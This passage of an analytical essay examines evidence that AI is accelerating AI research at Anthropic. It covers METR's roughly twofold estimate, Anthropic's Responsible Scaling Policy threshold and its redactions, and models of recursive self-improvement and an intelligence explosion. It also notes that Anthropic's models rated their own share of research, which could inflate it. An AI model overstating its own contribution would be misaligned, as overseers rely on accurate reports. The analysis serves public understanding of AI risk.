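| 0 | not at all | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | poorly | 2.3 times |
| 1 | fairly well | 3.2 times |
| 2 | very well | 5.5 times |

The ceiling of 2 applies only in the first row. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 4, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. So the same coding agent could make a researcher somewhat or vastly more productive, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research.

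### Eight times as much code

Kwa's note offers a way around that problem. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa asked what an eightfold rise would imply about "researcher uplift", which is 2 if AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

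He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of the guesses he collected. He also assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI helps only with code, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. If σ is 1, researchers still spend half their time coding, so eight times as much code means coding has become eight times faster. Their uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

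The result hardly changes for other elasticities, as these figures from Kwa's note show:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend more of their time on the other work as coding gets faster. They would write eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, and they benefit from the hours that the speed-up frees. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up is enough for them to write that much code.

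The eightfold rise also seems to rule out Amdahl's version. If extra code were useless without more of everything else, researchers would write only as much as the rest of their work could use, so their code output could at most double. Kwa also considers elasticities below 0.5 unlikely. At 0.3, for example, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times faster, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it.

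Kwa points out that the close agreement between the rows is a mathematical coincidence. The elasticity matters least when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight. Anthropic's figure for July to September was above 45. With 45 in the same formulas, the uplift is 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12.2 at 2. The method therefore gives a stable answer for the spring of 2026, but its answer for the summer depends heavily on the elasticity assumed.

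In a more realistic version, Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise would mean that they now write unimportant code 22.6 times faster and important code 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of about 2.5. Other plausible splits give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

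### What the extra code is worth

These results all assume that new code is as valuable as old code, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, which he calls sketchy, is that the same work takes 1.83 times as many lines with AI. If that is right, real output has risen about 4.4-fold, and his more realistic model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

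Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code when that increase began, and people who use the newer models don't find them much wordier. He concedes that code could become bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

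Researchers may also be writing code that does new things of little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI map how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The formulas account for sensible researchers, who would stop before such work displaced anything important, but not for people who write more code because it has become fun.

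Anthropic's method of counting contributors could also distort the average. It includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so salespeople who take up coding would be counted. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to matter much, and new coders would probably lower the average anyway.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush accepted that AI could plausibly double a single researcher's output, but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The simplest version of Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

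The study by Demirer and colleagues provides a rough outside check that favours Rush. If the GitHub developers in that study had spent half their time coding, Kwa's simplest formula would convert their 17.3-fold rise in lines of code into a 4.2-fold gain, well above the actual rise in pull requests (2.5-fold) or releases (1.3-fold). But researchers don't need customers for their experiments, so more of their extra code may be useful.

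### Research also needs chips

An uplift of 2.5 for researchers would not make research 2.5 times as fast, because they also need computing power for their experiments. If ten people can each prepare an experiment in a morning but the company has chips for only four, the other six experiments wait. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

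With the same number of chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and Kwa's best guess of 2.5 makes it 1.66 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are guesses, but the formula explains how Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress while individual researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

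By the same formula, tripling the number of chips speeds up research by a factor of 1.64 even if AI contributes nothing. Kwa estimates that computing power currently roughly triples every year. Measuring AI's contribution to research therefore requires separating it from the large effect of growing computing power.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it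 free use of its models for the work.

Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimates that the company's rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so that it made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. For example, the factor would be 1.9 if Anthropic's best models had gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the year after that.

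Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations make it less likely that the team found what it was looking for.

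The estimate varies with the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. The factor also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

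Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time leap and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. Such a leap would raise the average for only one year. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the company's public models could still make that argument. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the internal models.

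### Ruling out computing power

Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period, so METR had to ask whether this alone could explain the faster progress. Growth at a constant rate can't, because it produces constant progress. If a company triples the computing power it uses for training every year, and each tripling adds 10 points to its index, the index will rise by 10 points a year. To gain 20 points in a year, the company would have to triple its computing power twice, to nine times the previous level.

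METR could see how much computing power Anthropic had used for each kind of training, and it is confident that faster growth in that computing power did not cause the acceleration in progress. More computing power still produces better models, and Anthropic's models would have improved much less without it.

It is harder to show that the remaining cause was AI. A company can also make faster progress by hiring more people, finding a better training method or giving its researchers more chips for experiments. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on Epoch's index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Around that time, companies began to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and to rely more on reinforcement learning. Coding agents barely existed then, so they could hardly have caused the acceleration.

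METR believes that causes other than AI also played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses how uncertain this is. If the 80% figure is right, AI contributed about 0.72 of the 0.9 by which the factor exceeds 1, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Adjusting Kwa's best guess for researchers at Anthropic for chips, using Greenblatt's formula, gives nearly the same number, 1.66. The two estimates use different evidence, one the volume of code and the other the quality of the models. But both have wide margins of error, they describe different months, and a different exponent in the formula would widen the gap between them. They make a modest speed-up more believable but don't confirm its size.

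METR found that AI mostly helps researchers and does little of their work alone. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk was very low because its model could not automate research. METR had criticised this argument in a review published in May (METR (2026)), saying that AI could speed research up a great deal long before it could automate it.

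### What staff believe and what the index measures

Anthropic's employees report far greater gains than METR measured. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In a company survey in March, the median estimate was 4 times.

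METR treats the poll as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a gain on one person's tasks doesn't translate directly to the whole company. If researchers were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be 3.9 times as fast, well above the top of METR's range. An AI contribution of 1.7 would require them to be only about 2.7 times as productive, so on these figures the staff overestimated their gain more than fourfold.

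Like employees at an AI company, technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave rising estimates. They thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. The upward trend may well be real even if the levels are too high. METR's May review also criticized the way Anthropic surveyed its staff, citing small samples, coarse answer options and one missing answer that the company had counted as a "no".

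The index has the opposite weakness: it measures results precisely but covers only some kinds of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. Agents are especially good at producing practice material for gradable tasks. They can turn thousands of software projects into training exercises, as they did for *CodeMidas*, and a model trained on those exercises will score higher at coding. AI will then have made the index rise faster, but the model may be no better at deciding which experiment to run.

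The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd passes on the best guess at why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ, which is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd trusts Anthropic's more as a warning sign, because coding agents are what would speed up further research. That is a good reason to watch it, but the emphasis on coding also makes the index most sensitive to the skill that Anthropic has worked hardest to improve.

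The index could also understate progress. METR notes that it has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world abilities. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so they may no longer capture all of the improvement.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing: key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

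Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of the causes would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, although he also said that the secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial interests.

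Secrecy doesn't obviously make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR saw the evidence and reached its conclusion before the cuts, and thezvi infers that the published argument is weaker than the one METR wanted to make. But even the people who saw all the evidence disagreed about how to interpret it. METR also disclosed that companies could deny it access in future because of its criticism, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

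Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, discusses most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right for the claim that AI is noticeably speeding up research at Anthropic. But the evidence is much too imprecise to distinguish a 1.5-fold speedup from a 2-fold one, and Anthropic's own rules set a threshold at 2.

### Anthropic's threshold

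Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its own models, contains a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In practice, the company has asked whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. In April 2026, it concluded that AI clearly had not.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

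METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

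In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x at the time. After METR published its investigation in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. In a filing with US regulators that month, Anthropic warned that it might meet the threshold "imminently". McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands.

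Part of this disagreement is about what to count. METR's factor of about 2 covers progress from every cause, whereas Anthropic's test counts only the part due to AI. If AI's share is 80%, its contribution is about 1.7, so Anthropic could accept METR's findings and still be under the threshold of 2. At the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8, the same share would give about 2.4, well over the threshold. Neither side can settle this with the present data, and a precise threshold is hard to apply when the best estimate could be off by half.

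### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work under human supervision. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure would be too high if the models overestimated their own role.

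If the 26% of the work that AI leads had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For AI to make research 1.7 times as fast, researchers would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.26 times as fast. So most of AI's contribution need not come from the projects it leads, which fits METR's finding that it works mainly as an assistant. In practice, people still have to supervise the 26%, and they may choose to give Claude the easier parts.

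OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The word "intern" suggests more independence than OpenAI's data support. In October its agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the tasks in the definition are several times as long. An agent that needs a correction every few hours can still save a researcher days of work, but she has to spend some of the time saved checking whether it needs one.

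### Agents that attempt the research themselves

A more direct test is to give an agent a research problem and judge what it produces. Some problems can be scored precisely, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training competition that METR adapted for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. An agent has to come up with an idea, program it, run it and learn from the result, which are most of the steps in the 100-hour project.

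The speedrun leaves out the first step, since the organisers have already chosen the goal. It also gives quick feedback that much real research lacks. A trick that saves time on a tiny model may fail on one thousands of times larger, and testing it there is expensive. A researcher at an AI company has to guess which small results are worth testing at that size. Someone who guesses well will get more out of the same chips than someone who programs faster.

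METR also used the September evaluation to ask whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5. Testing the finished model could reveal little about this, because earlier models had helped to build it. METR needed to see how Anthropic's researchers had worked over the preceding months, which it could not learn from brief access to the model. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

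People who have worked on the same question are the natural judges of research that has no score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The researchers repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

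Two cases is a small sample, and the authors had spent months on their own approach, which may have made them hard to please. Newer models might do better. Still, the agents failed after the engineering had succeeded, so an agent that programmed ten times faster would probably have produced the same rejected papers sooner. The authors could have used the same agents to build their own experiments, supplying only the design and the interpretation themselves.

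## From faster AI research to superintelligence

AI helps Anthropic's researchers work faster, but they still decide what to work on. The argument for superintelligence is about what would happen if AI did their whole job. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

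Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this passage and dispute the word "unquestionably". The economists, from METR and several universities, argue that an explosion need not follow if improvements become harder to find or if something other than intelligence, such as computing power, runs short.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is better than people at everything. The present version starts with an AI that is good at AI research, so it needs more steps to reach superintelligence. First, AI must become able to do all of AI research. More research must produce better AI even when computing power is limited. Each improvement must speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Finally, the resulting systems must excel in all fields, including those where no program can check the answer.

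### Taking over the whole of research

Coding is only part of AI research, and AI still seems weaker at the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR raised this objection in February 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She thought automating all of AI research would take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity. One example is the agents that did all the engineering for two NeurIPS questions but still produced papers the original authors rejected.

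One reply is that an AI may not need to keep track of a whole large project to complete it. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide the project among the others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that workers need no wider understanding of it might take two months. But a two-month task would still be much easier than a six-month one.

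AI's judgement about research may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that Claude and human researchers made about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show whether Claude would have picked a question worth studying.

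In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became excellent, because both reward a system that tries a huge number of fairly easy ideas without tiring. This description fits tasks such as making a training program run faster. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that agents working alone on such tasks may soon use up the easy gains, a pattern they say is widely observed.

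A company could do AI research much faster without fully automating it. If people still had to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 20 times. The time people took to do their share would prevent any further speed-up.

### Research without more chips

A company that automated its researchers would suddenly have far more of them, but no additional chips for their experiments, which use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work, and only 10% to the final training of models.

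How much this matters depends on whether extra research labour can replace experiments. A better researcher might predict the results of five experiments and run only the sixth. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general formula, with the number of chips held constant, is:

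research speed = (0.55 × L^(−k) + 0.45)^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ) / σ

L is the amount of research labour compared with before and σ is the elasticity. The next table gives the results for 2.7 times as much labour, roughly what AI would have to be adding at Anthropic to explain its estimated effect on progress, and for 1,000 times as much:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 2.7 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
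|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times | 45 times | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5.6 times | 6.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

Today's gains look almost the same in all three rows, so they can't show what would happen after full automation. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes this point about METR's November findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's faster progress counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

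Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly by comparing how AI companies divided their spending as the relative prices of labour and computing changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

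Another objection is that some improvements work only in very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 study Cunningham's group cites, estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme version of this idea, a model's capability would be:

C = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, whereas doubling both A and T raises it to 400. In this model, many automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve almost nothing. One possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they could always expect more chips, and that they might look for different methods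 if the supply were fixed.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic of bottlenecks that would hold back progress over the next year. This is mild evidence against both objections. But Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks from the public report, and bottlenecks may take longer than a year to appear.

The supply of chips can also grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. This loop could speed up progress even if software research alone could not. But factories and data centres take years to build, and local protests helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

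### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Progress will speed up or slow down depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let software quality mean how efficiently a company's methods turn computing power into capability, and assume that it grows as total past research raised to a power r:

quality = (total research so far)^r

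To double quality, the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If research effort grows in proportion to quality, the company also does research twice as fast after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take 6.3 years at r = 1.2, 10 years at r = 1 and 24.6 years at r = 0.8.

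At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take only about 9.2 years in total. This is the mathematical form of Good's explosion, but real software would reach some limit first. The early years would be much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, since the second doubling would still take more than ten months.

Nobody can observe r directly. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes r equal to ln(3) / ln(3), or 1. But the published estimates of how fast software improves differ widely. Keeping their figure for research effort and changing only the growth in software quality gives these values:

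| Yearly growth in software quality | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3 times | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 |

The two lower growth rates cover only pretraining, while the two higher ones cover every stage of making a model. The newest estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold growth. It would imply a powerful explosion, but only if research effort has continued to triple each year. If effort has also grown tenfold, r is back at 1. Effort may well be growing faster than before, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

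According to Cunningham and colleagues, earlier studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, found that past software progress would not have accelerated on its own. Each advance made the next one harder, and companies kept up their pace by adding people and chips. Those studies do not show what happens when AI supplies the extra effort.

### How strong the loop is now

An r above 1 would not be enough today, because AI does not yet do all the research. Doubling software quality would also have to double research effort, and at present it probably adds much less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. They estimate from past models that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must rise by at least 15% per point to double over those 4.5 points.

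Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software quality would raise research effort by only about 47%, and without more people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

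Even 9% may be too high, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and covers only labour. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain over the same period. That is about 3% per point, so the loop would have to be roughly five times stronger to sustain itself. But if r is 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a true figure of 9% would exceed it. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies would need to measure than for determining whether the loop is strong enough.

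An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. In polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 and about 12 times with the company's best internal model a few months later. If they were right, and the newer model was less than five points better, their productivity rose by more than 15% per point. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour raises total research effort by only 46%, so the newer model would have to be less than three points better for research effort to rise that fast. The polls are weak evidence, but they show how quickly the loop could cross the threshold without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

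### Replies since November

The sceptical case comes mainly from Ramez Naam, who set it out in a September guest essay on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion (Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns mean each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up. He also argues that faster progress would need exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress had sped up.

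METR's report has weakened the last of these points. Naam now accepts that Anthropic has accelerated, although he thinks much of the rise came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have raised similar doubts.

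The economists' finding doesn't contradict METR's, which ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training. Davidson acknowledges that if hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments sped up significantly, less of the progress needs to be attributed to AI.

Imas and Garicano also show that each unit of progress takes more research than the last, and they conclude that an explosion is less likely. But that increase alone can't show whether an explosion is likely. At r = 1, every doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, and at r = 1.2 it takes 1.8 times as much. The loop would still accelerate at r = 1.2, because the supply of research from AI would grow faster than the amount needed. The economists' evidence matters because they also estimate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

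Davidson has moved the other way since November, but only moderately. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had expected, that a shortage of chips limits the value of this labour slightly less, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress. He still considers an explosion "far from inevitable" and thinks it could go either way. That seems a fair reading of METR's results, which cover one year of partial automation at one company.

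A real acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If this code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might make all the improvements of this kind within a year, which would look like the start of an explosion, but progress would then slow because the remaining problems would be ones AI couldn't solve.

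### From research skill to every other skill

Even if AI research kept accelerating forever, it might not produce superintelligence, because the feedback loop requires only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. AI could then solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry while remaining mediocre at messier work, such as running a café.

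The usual reply is that a superhuman AI researcher would find a way to close the gap, perhaps by discovering a method that lets models learn from as few examples as people need and keep learning on the job. The shortage of practice at messy work would then matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues accept that narrow progress could turn into broad progress this way.

But the automated researcher would have to recognise such a method when it found one. It could check within hours whether a new method helps a model learn programming, but to find out whether the method helps a model learn management, it would have to let the model manage something. Some of what is missing may also be information rather than methods. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham's group cites, argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and nobody has written down much of what experienced workers know.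 A very capable AI could collect that information, but only at the speed of ordinary work.

A rapid rise on a capabilities index therefore would not by itself show that superintelligence was close. It would be stronger evidence if newer models needed much less practice than older ones to learn unfamiliar, messy jobs.

### The forecasters' chain from coding to superintelligence

The most detailed forecasts that start from coding come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's forecasts now use three main milestones:

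- The automated coder could take over an AI company's coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- The superhuman AI researcher is so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
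- "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The group originally used METR's time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he now thought an 80% time horizon of one work year, rather than three, would be enough. He also thought the horizon was doubling every four months.

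If the trend holds steady, it will not reach 2,000 hours by mid-2028. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. Going from four hours to 2,000 takes about nine doublings, which at Kokotajlo's rate would take three years, until early 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore also depends on the trend speeding up. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether it will, and nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be enough for an automated coder.

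In August the group added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes their software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the growth of uplift minus 1. For example, if uplift starts at 1.5 and the 0.5 doubles three times, uplift rises to 2, then 3, then 5. The forecast date is when uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide. Coding uplift is closer to what matters for research, but it relies on productivity estimates, which workers often get badly wrong.

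METR's report then changed the forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, the earliest date of anyone in the group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, report that all of them now expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Their dates for the superhuman AI researcher come from several methods:

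| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

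These methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several rely on METR's estimates, one on self-reports, and another on ratings produced by Anthropic's own models. The earliest date needs the most caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Keeping only the runs that match METR's findings means relying on a small, unusual share of the runs from a model whose forecast had just been wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

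The 1.7 figure is uncertain because it depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also called for far more and better evidence.

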